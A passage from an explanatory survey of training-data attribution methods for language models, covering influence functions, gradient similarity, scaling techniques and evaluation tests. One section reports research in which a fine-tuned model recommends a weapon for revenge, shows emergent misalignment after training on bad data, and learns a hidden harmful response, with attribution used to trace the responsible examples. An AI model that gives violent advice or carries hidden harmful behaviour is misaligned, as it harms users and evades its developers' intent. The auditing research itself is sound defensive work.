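cos(g(q), g(z)) = cos(r_q, r_z) × cos(x_q, x_z),

where r is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The first cosine can never be negative for texts with the same label, but it can be for texts with different ones.

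Hanawa and colleagues credit both loss-gradient scores to Charpiat's group, but that group's kernel uses gradients of the model's output rather than the loss. Switching from one kind of gradient to the other can move a text from most similar to least similar on a list.

### Removal from the training set

Influence functions estimate what would happen if the developer removed training text z and retrained the model to its optimum. Taking a single extra training step on z differs from including it in the training set from the start.

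At the optimum, the loss gradients of the N training texts add up to zero. Without z, a gradient of −g(z)/N is left over, and the parameters have to move to cancel it. How far they move depends on the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The new optimum is approximately θ + H⁻¹g(z)/N, so the query's loss rises by about

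g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) / N.

Removing one training text has little effect where the loss curves sharply, because the remaining texts hold the parameters in place, but it can make a large difference where the loss is nearly flat. N is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking and can be omitted. Without H⁻¹, the formula reduces to the gradient dot product.

The derivation assumes that training reached an optimum and that removing one text changes the parameters only slightly. Training of a large language model usually stops well before any optimum, so the formula is approximate, and so is interpreting its result as the effect of leaving that text out of training.

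TracIn, a method from 2020, drops the idea of an optimum and follows the training run instead. Whenever the developer trained on z, the query's loss changed by roughly −η g(q) · g(z), with the gradients taken at that moment. Adding up these changes would show how much z reduced the query's loss over the whole run, but this would require the parameters from every step. In practice, TracIn uses a handful of saved checkpoints:

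η₁ g₁(q) · g₁(z) + η₂ g₂(q) · g₂(z) + …,

where g₁ is the gradient at the first checkpoint, and so on. This can credit a text that the model learned from early and now fits perfectly, for which the final gradient would be almost zero.

### A toxicity classifier worked through

Suppose a logistic classifier predicts whether a text is toxic from two features, the number of insults (x₁) and whether the text mentions a social group (x₂). Its weights are 1 and 2 and it has no bias, so f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ and the predicted probability of toxicity is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). The query mentions a group and contains no insult, so its features are (0, 1) and p = 0.88.

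In this model, the output gradient is the feature vector, and the loss gradient is (p − y) times the feature vector. With the predicted label as y, the query's loss gradient is (0, −0.12). The table compares the query with three training texts, and its last column gives the estimated rise in the query's loss after removing each text. For simplicity, the estimate uses a Hessian computed from these three texts alone, although the weights (1, 2) do not minimise their loss.

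| Training text | Label | Probability of "toxic" | Label-free similarity | Gradient dot product | Gradient cosine | Estimated effect of removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (1, 1) | toxic | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.006 | 0.71 | 0.035 |
| B (0, 1) | benign | 0.88 | 1 | −0.105 | −1 | −0.72 |
| C (2, 0) | toxic | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.019 |

B has exactly the same features as the query, so their label-free similarity is 1. But B is labeled benign, so training on it lowers the probability of "toxic" for both texts, and their gradient cosine is −1, the lowest possible value. A reader who sees only the top of a list sorted by gradient cosine would see A, a toxic text with an insult, which makes the prediction look reasonable. B is much better evidence that the classifier reacts to the mere mention of a group.

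If the auditor decides that the query is really benign and uses that label instead, the signs reverse, so B scores 1 and A scores −0.71. The scores therefore depend on whether the auditor wants to explain the model's answer or find texts that would have supported the right one.

Text C has the same predicted probability as the query, 0.88, but its probability comes from two insults. No parameter affects both texts, so their similarity is 0.

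The influence function nevertheless gives C a small negative value. Without C, training would lower the weight on insults and raise the weight on groups to keep A's score high. The model would then score the query as more toxic. The Hessian accounts for this indirect effect through A, which a comparison of two gradients can't.

The estimate for B is impossible because the query's loss is only 0.13 and can't fall by 0.72. The approximation is meant for small changes, and removing one of three texts is far too large a change. The sign and order of the estimates are still informative, but their sizes don't predict the actual change in loss.

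### One form for many scores

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, show that many of these methods share the form

score of training text i for query x = αᵢ × K(xᵢ, x).

Each training text has a weight αᵢ, which is the same for every query. The kernel K measures how similar the training text is to the query. Yeh's group had split three influence measures in a similar way.

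Tsai and colleagues start with conditions that a reasonable score should meet. If a training text has no effect on the model's output for that same text, it should have no effect on other outputs. If one text has no effect on another, the second should have no effect on the first. Scores should also change smoothly as the query changes. They add two technical conditions and prove that a score meets all five exactly when it has the form above. The choice of conditions is debatable, but the form is useful even to someone who rejects them.

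An influence function that predicts the query's output instead of its loss multiplies a weight, −ℓ′ for the training text, by a kernel, ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x). If H is replaced with the identity matrix, the kernel becomes the dot product of output gradients, which is the similarity measure from Charpiat's group. Representer points, a 2018 method, use the dot product of the vectors just before the last layer as the kernel. TracIn sums several such products because the weight and the kernel change between checkpoints.

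Separating the two factors lets a developer replace one and keep the other. Because ℓ′ is almost zero for most training texts in a finished model, Tsai and colleagues added up each text's ℓ′ over the training run and computed the kernel only on the final model. In removal tests on a toxicity classifier with 1.6 million parameters, this nearly doubled the measured effect, from 1.10 to 2.08. The method needs no stored checkpoints, but someone has to record the ℓ′ values during training, so an auditor who arrives later can't use it.

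The form also shows that a text can rank high either because it is similar to this query in particular or because its weight is so large that it ranks high for almost any query.

### Why the same few texts keep coming back

The dot product of two gradients is

g(q) · g(z) = ‖g(q)‖ × ‖g(z)‖ × cos(g(q), g(z)).

For a given query, ‖g(q)‖ is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends on the length of g(z) times its cosine with g(q). A nearly unrelated training text, with a gradient of length 40 and a cosine of 0.05, scores 2.0 per unit of query gradient length. It therefore ranks above a text with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9, which scores 0.9.

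Large gradients typically come from texts that the model gets wrong, including mislabelled ones. In the toxicity example, B's gradient is 13 times as long as A's. If B were mislabelled, it would still have a large positive or negative score for every query that mentions a group.

Hanawa and colleagues found that, in an image classifier, the dot product and the influence function selected almost nothing but the very few training images with extremely large gradients. The same images came up for queries from different classes. The influence function has this problem because it is also a dot product, between gradients multiplied by H^(−1/2).

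Dividing by the length solves it for both. For the dot product, the result is the gradient cosine. For the influence function, it is relative influence, which Hanawa's group attribute to Barshan and colleagues (2020):

g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) / (√(g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q)) × √(g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z))).

The last square root measures how much z affects the model's losses in general. Relative influence therefore favours texts whose effect on this query is large compared with their effect on everything else. In the example, it is 0.85 for A, −1 for B and −0.17 for C.

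For a small recurrent network classifying news articles, normalising raised the share of queries whose top-ranked training text had the label the model predicted. The share rose from 24 percent to nearly 100 percent with the influence function, and from 76 percent to nearly 100 percent with the dot product. Some of this increase follows from the method itself, because the direction of a loss gradient depends on the label.

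Normalising can hide an outlier that really did change the model's answer. Its large gradient is relevant, but relative influence may rank it below a text that made hardly any difference. The ordinary influence function is therefore better for finding the text whose removal would do most to fix an error, while normalised scores are usually more helpful for understanding a single prediction. Cosine similarity also treats very short gradients like any others, although their direction is unreliable. When the model fits a text almost perfectly, rounding errors or leftover label noise may determine much of that direction.

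### Storing and comparing gradients in large models

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the gradient for one text takes up 8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, and the gradients for 10,000 texts take up 80 terabytes. Computing the full Hessian is infeasible even for BERT, where it would have about 12 quadrillion entries.

Part of the storage problem has an exact solution. In a linear layer, the gradient of the weights is a sum of products: at each token t, the vector aₜ that enters the layer times the gradient gₜ at its output. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, use the fact that a program can keep these two sets of vectors instead of the full gradient. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 128 tokens, this means storing about 1 million numbers instead of 17 million. The dot product for two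 texts is then the sum, over all pairs of tokens t and s, of

(aₜ · aₛ) × (gₜ · gₛ).

A pair of tokens contributes much to the similarity score only if the layer receives similar vectors at both tokens and changing its output there would affect the loss in a similar way. The number of token pairs grows quickly with text length, so the software estimates the work required for each layer and builds the full gradient where that takes less work than comparing pairs.

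Random projection reduces the storage further by multiplying the gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than the gradient has entries. Dot products between the shortened gradients stay close to the original ones on average. TRAK, a method from 2023, projects the full gradient, while LoGRA projects the vectors aₜ and gₜ separately. Reducing each vector to 64 numbers leaves 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries for the layer described above, about one four-thousandth of the original number. LoRIF saves more space by storing the projected gradients in low-rank form.

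K-FAC, the standard approximation to the Hessian, treats each layer separately. It replaces the layer's part of the Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one summarising the vectors that enter the layer and the other the gradients at its output. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the full block would have about 280 trillion entries, while the two matrices have 34 million in total. EK-FAC uses the same structure but estimates the curvature in each direction more accurately. Both methods ignore interactions between layers.

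Liu and colleagues tested their software, dattri-LLM, by running gradient dot products, K-FAC and EK-FAC on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. They used four H200 graphics processors with 141 gigabytes of memory each. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model's weights alone take up 220 of the 564 gigabytes. On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as the fastest rival. Some rivals could not project the curvature matrices and had to handle them at full size, so the most informative comparison is with LogIX at matched compression and batch size. In that comparison, dattri-LLM was 3.8 times as fast for K-FAC and EK-FAC, on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

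These runs show that gradient methods are feasible for a model of that size, but each run scored only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. Steerling-8B's main training run used 1.2 trillion tokens, more than 4 million times as many. An auditor could score a few thousand candidate texts on such hardware, but searching a large model's complete training data would take far more computation.

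The dot product is also approximate because it assumes plain gradient descent, whereas developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales every parameter's step according to its past gradients. A large gradient on one parameter may therefore produce only a small step. LESS (a method for selecting training data) and AdamW-influence correct for this by first converting the training gradient into the step the optimiser would take. This correction requires the optimiser's internal state, which developers rarely release with a model.

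### Adapter layers and distilled encoders

Another way to shrink the gradients is to compute them for only some of the parameters. LoRA adapters are small matrices that developers add to a model's layers and train in place of the original weights. For the layer with 17 million weights, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000. LESS computes gradients only for such adapters, which makes sense if the developer trained the model with adapters. If the developer trained all the weights, adapter gradients only approximate the full ones.

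In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) train a separate small model to predict gradient similarity. They compute adapter gradients for a sample of texts, taking the loss only on the responses, and measure the cosine between the gradients of each training text and each query. They use the cosine so that texts with large gradients don't dominate, and leave out the inverse Hessian because estimates of it can be unstable. They then train an encoder with 68 million parameters to rank the texts in a similar order by the cosines between its vectors. Scoring a new text takes one pass through the trained encoder and no gradients.

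With Qwen3-4B as the model to explain, the encoder was 35 times as fast as LoGRA on the same model and 18 times as fast as LoGRA on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Because the encoder takes time to prepare, it saves time overall only on larger collections: above about 7,100 texts compared with LESS and 25,000 compared with LoGRA, when both are run on Qwen3-1.7B.

They also used Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters, to test how well several methods could find toxic chats. Each method ranked two pools of 10,000 chats, each with 66 toxic ones, by similarity to a set of toxic reference texts. The quality measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one. The times are for the first pool.

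| Method | First pool | Second pool | Time in seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 0.292 | 0.295 | not reported |
| Pythia's internal vectors | 0.404 | 0.422 | 230 |
| The encoder before distillation | 0.544 | 0.554 | 126 |
| Influcoder | 0.646 | 0.714 | 126, plus 247 for preparation |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 0.689 | 1,373 |
| LESS | 0.659 | 0.758 | 4,801 |
| DataInf (adapter gradients with an approximate inverse Hessian) | 0.152 | 0.176 | 5,037 |

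Influcoder performs nearly as well as LESS in under a tenth of the time, including preparation. DataInf takes the longest and performs worst, so adding curvature information does not always improve results.

The results are less encouraging for explaining Pythia in particular. The encoder already reached 0.544 without any information from Pythia, well above the score for Pythia's own vectors. Its distillation data included other toxic chats, and it may have learned from them what toxic text generally looks like. It could then do well here even without capturing the peculiar confusions that an auditor is looking for. Kachler and colleagues also report that performance drops sharply on kinds of data absent from the distillation set. An auditor investigating an unexpected behaviour is quite likely to be working with such data, and would do better to compute real gradients on a smaller collection.

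### Reversing the direction

The gradient dot product is symmetric, so a training step on the query changes the loss of a training text by the same amount as a step on that text changes the loss of the query. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) use this symmetry in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* to search for the sources of an output without computing a gradient for every training text.

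One method starts with two copies of the trained model. One copy is trained for ten small steps to make the generated text more likely, and the other for ten small steps to make it less likely. Each step is smaller for parameters that matter a lot to the training data in general, which limits the damage to everything else the model has learned. Every training text is then ranked by how much its loss differs between the two copies.

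This method requires no stored gradients and takes fairly little compute for a single query. But each further query requires training two new copies of the model and running the whole training set through both. Computing and storing gradients takes a lot of compute up front, but they can then be reused for any number of queries.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-style models they had trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and 2 million tokens of literature. On the Wikipedia model, one more training step on the method's ten highest-ranked texts changed the probability of the query by 78 percent on average, compared with 57 percent for texts found by word overlap. Word overlap did better when only the highest-ranked text was used, with a change of 159 percent compared with 134 percent for the method.

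Both the ranking and this test use absolute values, so a text that works against the output ranks as high as one that supports it. In the toxicity example, B would rank first, but a reader would need the sign of the change to know that B counts against the prediction.

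## Why examples similar to the model need not share a class

People label the texts, while model similarity depends on what the trained model computes for them. Training makes similar texts more likely to share a label, since a classifier can hardly separate texts that have nearly the same representation. Similar texts can still have different labels, because some labels are wrong and classifiers confuse texts that people can tell apart. Texts with the same label can also be dissimilar to the model, since a single label often covers texts with little in common.

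### Four combinations of label and similarity

An auditor can compare the label the model predicted for a query with the retrieved example's label in the dataset. The auditor can also measure how similar the two texts are with a score that uses no labels, such as the cosine of their last-layer vectors.

| | High model similarity | Low model similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same label | Expected behaviour, or a misleading cue that both texts contain | Two separate routes to one label |
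| Different labels | A confusion, a labelling error or an ambiguous label | Usually no relation |

Most pairs in a typical list have high similarity and the same label. One would expect such pairs from a working classifier, but they don't prove that it works for good reasons. The jumping man's four neighbours all had the label that BERT wrongly predicted. Both texts in such a pair may contain a spurious cue, a feature that occurs with a label in the training data but is not a reason for it.

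High similarity between texts with different labels is usually worth investigating. Text B in the toxicity example has the same features as the query but a benign label, so either the classifier wrongly treats the mention of a group as toxic or an annotator mislabelled B. Running the classifier on the retrieved example helps narrow down the cause. If it predicts the example's own label, it can distinguish the two texts, which lie close together on opposite sides of its boundary. If it predicts the query's label instead, somebody has to read the example and judge whether the classifier or the label is wrong. Sometimes neither is clearly wrong, as with a story about IBM hiring more workers, which could reasonably count as business or technology news.

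Texts can also share a label and have almost no similarity. Text C gets the same toxicity score as the query, but from insults alone. An auditor who tested this classifier only on insults would never notice that mentioning a group is enough to get that score. One such pair is weak evidence that the classifier reaches the label in different ways, because two ordinary toxic comments on different subjects may also have little similarity. The evidence is stronger if the texts with one label form several clusters, with high similarity within each cluster and little between them.

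Most random pairs have different labels and low similarity, which usually needs no explanation. However, a strongly negative score is different from a low one. A gradient cosine near −1, such as B's, often means that the model treats the texts as very similar even though their labels differ.

### Three tests for similarity scores

Hanawa and colleagues accept an example as an explanation only if it shares the predicted label, and they made this requirement one of three tests for similarity scores.

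The model randomization test checks whether a similarity score depends on what the model learned in training. Researchers rank the training examples by similarity to a query, first with the trained model and then with a copy whose parameters are random. They compare the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. If the order hardly changes, the score can't reflect what the model learned.

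In the identical class test, the example with the highest score must carry the label that the model predicted for the query.

The identical subclass test checks for a finer match than the labels used in training. Researchers randomly merge a dataset's classes into two new classes, A and B, and train a model to tell them apart. For example, world news and sports could become A, while business and technology become B. For each query that the model classifies correctly, the top example must come from the same original class. A football story should retrieve another sports story, even though the model received only the label A. The researchers merge classes at random so that natural groupings of topics don't raise any score.

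They ran the tests on two image datasets, two text datasets and two datasets of numerical tables. Each test had ten rounds, and in each round they trained a new model on a random part of the training data and drew 500 test inputs. The models were logistic regressions and neural networks with at most 2.2 million parameters. The table gives the average share of queries that passed.

| Score | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
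| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence function | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of last-layer vectors | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of vectors from all layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, the only score that did well on all three tests. The influence function did badly because it repeatedly ranked the few examples with very large gradients highest.

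The averages make the gradient cosine look somewhat better than it is because they cover different models. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the rows for hidden vectors average over seven neural networks, while the gradient cosine's row also includes six logistic regressions. On the seven networks alone, the gradient cosine averages 0.72 on the subclass test, compared with 0.74 for vectors from all layers and 0.64 for those from the last layer.

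The cosine of vectors from all layers failed the randomization test because the two rankings had correlations of 0.78 on an image dataset of handwritten digits and 0.77 on one of the table datasets. The correlations on the text datasets were only 0.26 and 0.12. The last-layer cosine passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on the same table dataset, so the line between passing and failing is fairly arbitrary.

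### What the tests found on text

The two text datasets were TREC, a collection of questions sorted into six classes by the kind of answer they call for, such as a place or a number, and AG News, which has four topics. The neural network for both was a small recurrent one that reads text in both directions, with 20,000 parameters for TREC and 27,000 for AG News. BERT is more than 4,000 times as large.

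| Score | TREC, class | AG News, class | TREC, subclass | AG News, subclass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient cosine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Relative influence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Cosine of last-layer vectors | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Cosine of vectors from all layers | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Cosine of the raw inputs | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

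On the TREC subclasses, the cosine of the raw inputs, which uses nothing from the trained model, did as well as the gradient cosine. This is probably because questions that call for the same kind of answer often share words such as "where" or "how many". Any score that matches human categories will do well on the subclass test, so the test alone can't show that a score captures anything about the model.

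The AG News results are weaker than they look. If each new class contains two topics of equal size, a score that always retrieved an example from the right class, regardless of topic, would pass half the time. The last-layer cosine passed 54 percent of the time. The gradient cosine passed 65 percent of the time, so it clearly reflected topic to some extent, but its top example was on another topic in about a third of cases.

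Longer lists make this more obvious. With the gradient cosine, the top ten examples all had the predicted label for 96 percent of TREC queries and practically all AG News queries, but they all came from the right subclass for only 37 percent of TREC queries and 4 percent of AG News queries. The ten examples for a news prediction would therefore almost always share a label but cover mixed topics.

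A score that retrieves examples from mixed topics may be reflecting the network accurately. Training a network only to tell A from B does not directly teach it to separate world news from sports. Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that any score would fail the subclass test if the model did not distinguish the subclasses. To check for this, they plotted the networks' hidden vectors. The TREC questions formed fairly clear groups, but the AG News topics formed groups without definite boundaries. Some of the failures on AG News may therefore come from what the network learned, and if so, a score that neatly separated the topics would misrepresent the network.

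### Does a useful example need the same label?

Hanawa and colleagues argue for the class requirement because an example with another label can make a correct answer look wrong to users. They cite research from 2015 which found that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it err. Their argument for the subclass requirement is similar: some users may accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, because both have eyes, but a developer can't count on every user to see the connection. They did not test either argument on users.

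The gradient cosine passes the class test partly because the loss gradient depends on the label. Suppose a logistic classifier with three labels gives a query probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and so predicts the first label. A training text with identical features gets the same probabilities. Its gradient cosine with the query is 1 if it carries the first label, −0.96 if it carries the second, and −0.58 if it carries the third. An unrelated text scores about 0, so a search for the highest gradient cosine would rank the text with identical features below unrelated texts if it carried the second or third label.

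In one image experiment, a logistic regression classified only 35 percent of small object photographs correctly, yet the gradient cosine passed the class test for almost every query. The cosine of the raw images passed for 26 percent. A classifier this poor has learned little about which photographs belong together, so the near-perfect score must come largely from the label in the formula. Discarding all candidates with a different label before the search would give the same result with any other score.

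The label doesn't explain everything, though. The loss doesn't include subclass names, and when Hanawa and colleagues ranked images by the label-dependent part of the gradient cosine alone, the ranking did no better than chance on the subclass test. The rest of the gradient must therefore carry information about which inputs the network treats as alike within a class.

One of the researchers' examples shows what an auditor could lose by insisting on the same label. The AG News network classified the sports headline "Tougher rules won't soften Law's game" as technology news. The nearest training example, measured by the cosine of last-layer vectors, is a sports headline about the Devil Rays being stuck in Florida hours before a game. It fails the class test because the network predicted technology, but its label is the correct one for the test headline, which suggests that the network was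 close to the right answer.

The dot product of the same vectors retrieved "World's top game players battle for cash", a technology story, which passes the test. Together, the two examples suggest that the word "game" connects the query to both sports and video games. This is only a guess, but it gives an auditor something specific to check, which neither example does alone.

Some differences between labels are harder to interpret. "Kerry widens lead in California, poll finds" is a world news headline that the network classified correctly. The gradient cosine retrieved another poll about Kerry, also world news. The last-layer cosine retrieved a headline from the technology class about a strong hurricane approaching the Bahamas and Florida. The words "approaches" and "Bahamas" were not in the network's vocabulary, so it received little more than a strong hurricane, Florida and the name of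 the news agency Reuters. Both headlines contain the agency's name and a US state, either of which could explain the similarity. The published example doesn't include the network's prediction for the hurricane story, which an auditor would want to know first.

Hanawa and colleagues describe their tests as minimal requirements for explanations that support a prediction, and say that different kinds of explanation need different scores. Requiring similar examples to share a class is therefore reasonable for a short explanation shown to an ordinary user, but it is a poor rule for an audit, where pairs that look wrong are often the most useful. An auditor can rank candidates with a score that doesn't use labels and show both labels next to each pair. If only gradient cosines are available, the pairs with the most negative values are worth reading as well as those with the highest.

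In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) used both class tests on image classifiers and added a test in which the right example comes from a different true class. They put the same artificial mark on some training images of one class, so that the mark became a cue for that class. They then marked test images from the other classes and kept those that the classifier now assigned to the marked class. A score passes if its top example for such a test image is one of the marked training images. The example's class then matches the test image's predicted label but not its true one. When a prediction is wrong, it therefore matters which of these two labels an auditor compares with the example's class. A match with the predicted label is consistent with the model's answer, while a difference from the true label points to the mistake.

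### A cue that appears under both labels

The most influential examples for a query can look nothing like it and still share a pattern with it. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) found this in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, one of the first studies of influence functions on BERT. They trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs from MNLI, with the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" merged into "not entailed". They explained its predictions on 30 examples from HANS, where every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. A model that relies on shared words will answer "entailed" too often on such examples.

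One query pairs the statement that the manager was encouraged by the secretary with the claim that the secretary encouraged the manager. BERT correctly answered "entailed". The training examples that most supported this answer included "Because you're having fun" paired with itself, and "Inverse price caps" paired with "Inward caps on price". One of the examples that most opposed it paired a sentence about a coalition that promotes awareness of personal finance with a false claim made by rearranging that sentence's words, and was labeled "not entailed".

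None of these examples is about managers or secretaries, but in each one the two sentences share many words, and some examples reverse the order of phrases, as the query does. Han and colleagues concluded that BERT might be relying on shared words instead of the relation between active and passive sentences. The supporting and opposing examples point to the same cue although their labels differ, so a search restricted to one label would have found only half of this evidence.

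To measure the pattern, they plotted each training example's influence against the share of words its two sentences have in common, and fitted a quadratic curve. A positive quadratic coefficient means that shared words are more frequent among the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents than among the examples in between. The average coefficient was 0.00328 for HANS queries that BERT classified as entailed, 0.00330 for those it classified as not entailed, and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI queries.

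They also added "not" to the second sentence of HANS examples that had been entailments. The coefficient for shared words fell from 3.05 to 0.53, and the coefficient for negation rose from −1.13 to 0.27. So changing the query's features changed which features the influential examples had in common.

Han and colleagues take the nearly equal coefficients for the two answers as a sign that BERT still detected the shared words when it answered "not entailed". Another possible explanation is that influential examples simply resemble the query in how many words their sentences share, whether or not this overlap decided the answer. The researchers say that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to conclude that the model used it.

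To test the influence scores for BERT, they removed the 10 percent of training examples with the most positive influence on each query and trained the model again. Its confidence in the original answer fell by 11.6 percent on average, whereas it rose by 0.1 percent when they removed a random 10 percent. This suggests that the 1,000 most influential examples together contributed to BERT's confidence, but it doesn't show that any single example did, or that the words shared by an example's sentences did.

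The lists were also sensitive to small changes in the query. Han and colleagues scored how much each word in the query supported the prediction, then deleted the word that counted most strongly against it. On average, only 33 percent of the ten most influential examples stayed the same, compared with 79 percent when they deleted a word of medium importance. An auditor would do well to reword a query slightly and repeat the search before drawing conclusions from a short list.

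*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) also examined the same cue, using 1,000 HANS examples. Its method retrieves training examples and highlights the words in them that mattered to the prediction. For queries that models wrongly classified as entailment, it highlighted the words shared by the two sentences with fair to good success. The highlighting leaves the reader less to guess, although the test rests on the assumption that shared words caused the errors.

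### Incidental details in a query

An answer of several sentences from a generative model contains many details, and an auditor may care about only one aspect. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that influence functions computed for a single query tend to retrieve training examples with similar syntax or wording rather than similar meaning.

Their main example is a question about how to take revenge on somebody. A fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters recommended a weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. The researchers grouped the training data by the features of a sparse autoencoder and added up the influence of each group. With ordinary influence functions, the most influential groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, none of which explains why the model encouraged violence.

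Their alternative changes the target of the influence function. They take a direction v in the model's hidden vectors that stands for a trait, in this case "evil", and measure how strongly it is present with f_v = v · a, where a is the hidden vector. The score of a training example z for a query q is then

∇f_v(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z).

The formula uses the gradient of the trait's strength in place of the gradient of the query's loss and is otherwise unchanged. With this change, the leading groups for the same question about revenge were about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

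This comparison covers only one query and supports a narrower claim than the paper makes. Legal terms are part of the answer's subject matter, so the ordinary influence function may have matched its incidental content rather than its syntax or wording. The study doesn't test whether format, such as lists or headings, affects the results. In the filtering experiments, averaging over the five most "evil" answers instead of using one made little difference. Averaging would probably have helped if reliance on a single query were the main problem.

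Han's group measured the overlap between the two sentences inside each training example, but Kowal and colleagues also cite them as finding that influential examples often overlap in wording with the query. The sentences about having fun and price caps share hardly any words with the one about the manager and the secretary. Han's result is evidence that influential examples resemble the query in form, but not that they share its vocabulary.

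The retraining experiments provide indirect support. The researchers fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained, respectively, biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to maths problems. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The researchers ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-scoring ones and trained again. On all four datasets, removing the examples ranked highest by concept influence reduced the "evil" trait in Qwen more than removing those ranked highest by ordinary influence functions.

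This setting also shows why a search for similar topics can miss the cause of a behaviour. Training on many wrong solutions to school maths problems may contribute to a model giving advice on revenge, though the two have nothing obvious in common. A simpler method, which takes the dot product of v with each training text's hidden vector, sometimes failed completely on the maths data, where the methods that use gradients did better.

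On a real dataset of conversations with an assistant, the simple method did best. A model trained on only the 5 percent of examples that the method ranked as safest had an "evil" score of 0.8 out of 100, against about 2.3 for a model trained on the full dataset, and the two models scored the same for following instructions. The method was also about 20 times as fast as influence functions when scoring 1,000 examples.

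Concept influence retrieves examples related to the trait partly because the user has named the trait in advance. This is useful for an auditor who wants to know where a known behaviour comes from, but less so for an unexplained answer, where nobody knows yet which trait to look for. In one small experiment, researchers instead compared the internal features of a 33-million-parameter model before and after it learned a hidden harmful response. The new features retrieved the responsible training examples well without anyone describing the response. A change that stands out less in the training data may be harder to isolate.

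### Agreement with human judgements

Models' similarity judgements can also be compared with people's, and for single words they come surprisingly close. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 generative models with judgements from 1,322 people. Each question gave an anchor word and two others, and people chose the one closer in meaning to the anchor. A model's choice was the word whose internal vector had the higher cosine with the anchor's vector. The comparison used 2,539 questions, each with at least 17 human answers and a clear majority.

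An individual person agreed with the majority 82 percent of the time on average. The models' vectors agreed with it 59 to 82 percent of the time, and all versions trained to follow instructions reached at least 77 percent. Model size made no consistent difference. The models' figures are slightly inflated because each model's best layer was chosen using results on the same questions.

The title comes from one of the exceptions. For the anchor "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but in every model without instruction training, the vector for "cat" was closer to the one for "rat". Both choices are reasonable, because the question didn't specify which kind of similarity to use. Cats and rats are both small mammals, while "meow" is associated with cats.

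The vectors were also a poor guide to how much people agreed with each other. The correlation between how much closer one candidate word was to the anchor than the other and how strongly people agreed was below 0.4. A large gap in cosine between the first and second example on a list therefore doesn't mean that most people would see a large difference.

A model's answers about which texts are similar can differ from the similarities between its vectors. Measured by its vectors, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters agreed with the majority on 80 percent of the questions, but it agreed on only 48 percent when Linhardt and colleagues asked it in words. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters reached 82 percent both ways. Asking a small model which texts it finds similar is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its representations.

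These results concern isolated words in general-purpose models and probably don't apply to a classifier fine-tuned on one task. The fine-tuned inference model, for example, paired courtship dances with heated hotel pools, which few people would do.

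## Testing whether retrieved examples reflect how the model works

Researchers can't tell whether a retrieved example reflects how the model works just by reading it beside the text it was matched to. They therefore change the training data and see how the model's answers change, or plant texts whose effect they already know. Comparing the lists of examples that different methods retrieve takes much less computation, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

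### Removing texts and training again

The most direct check is to remove the retrieved texts, retrain the model and see whether its answer to the query changes. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) did this with two BERT classifiers. One learned to label film-review sentences as positive or negative from 6,920 examples, and the other learned natural language inference from 10,000 MNLI examples. For each of 50 queries, the researchers removed the 50 or 500 training texts that an attribution method ranked highest. The table gives the average fall in the probability of the original answer, in percentage points.

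| Method | Reviews, 50 removed | Reviews, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random choice | 2.8 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Nearest vectors, Euclidean | 2.8 | 54.0 | 10.2 | 26.6 |
| Nearest vectors, cosine | 7.2 | 43.0 | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| Influence function | 5.4 | 52.6 | 4.2 | 40.7 |
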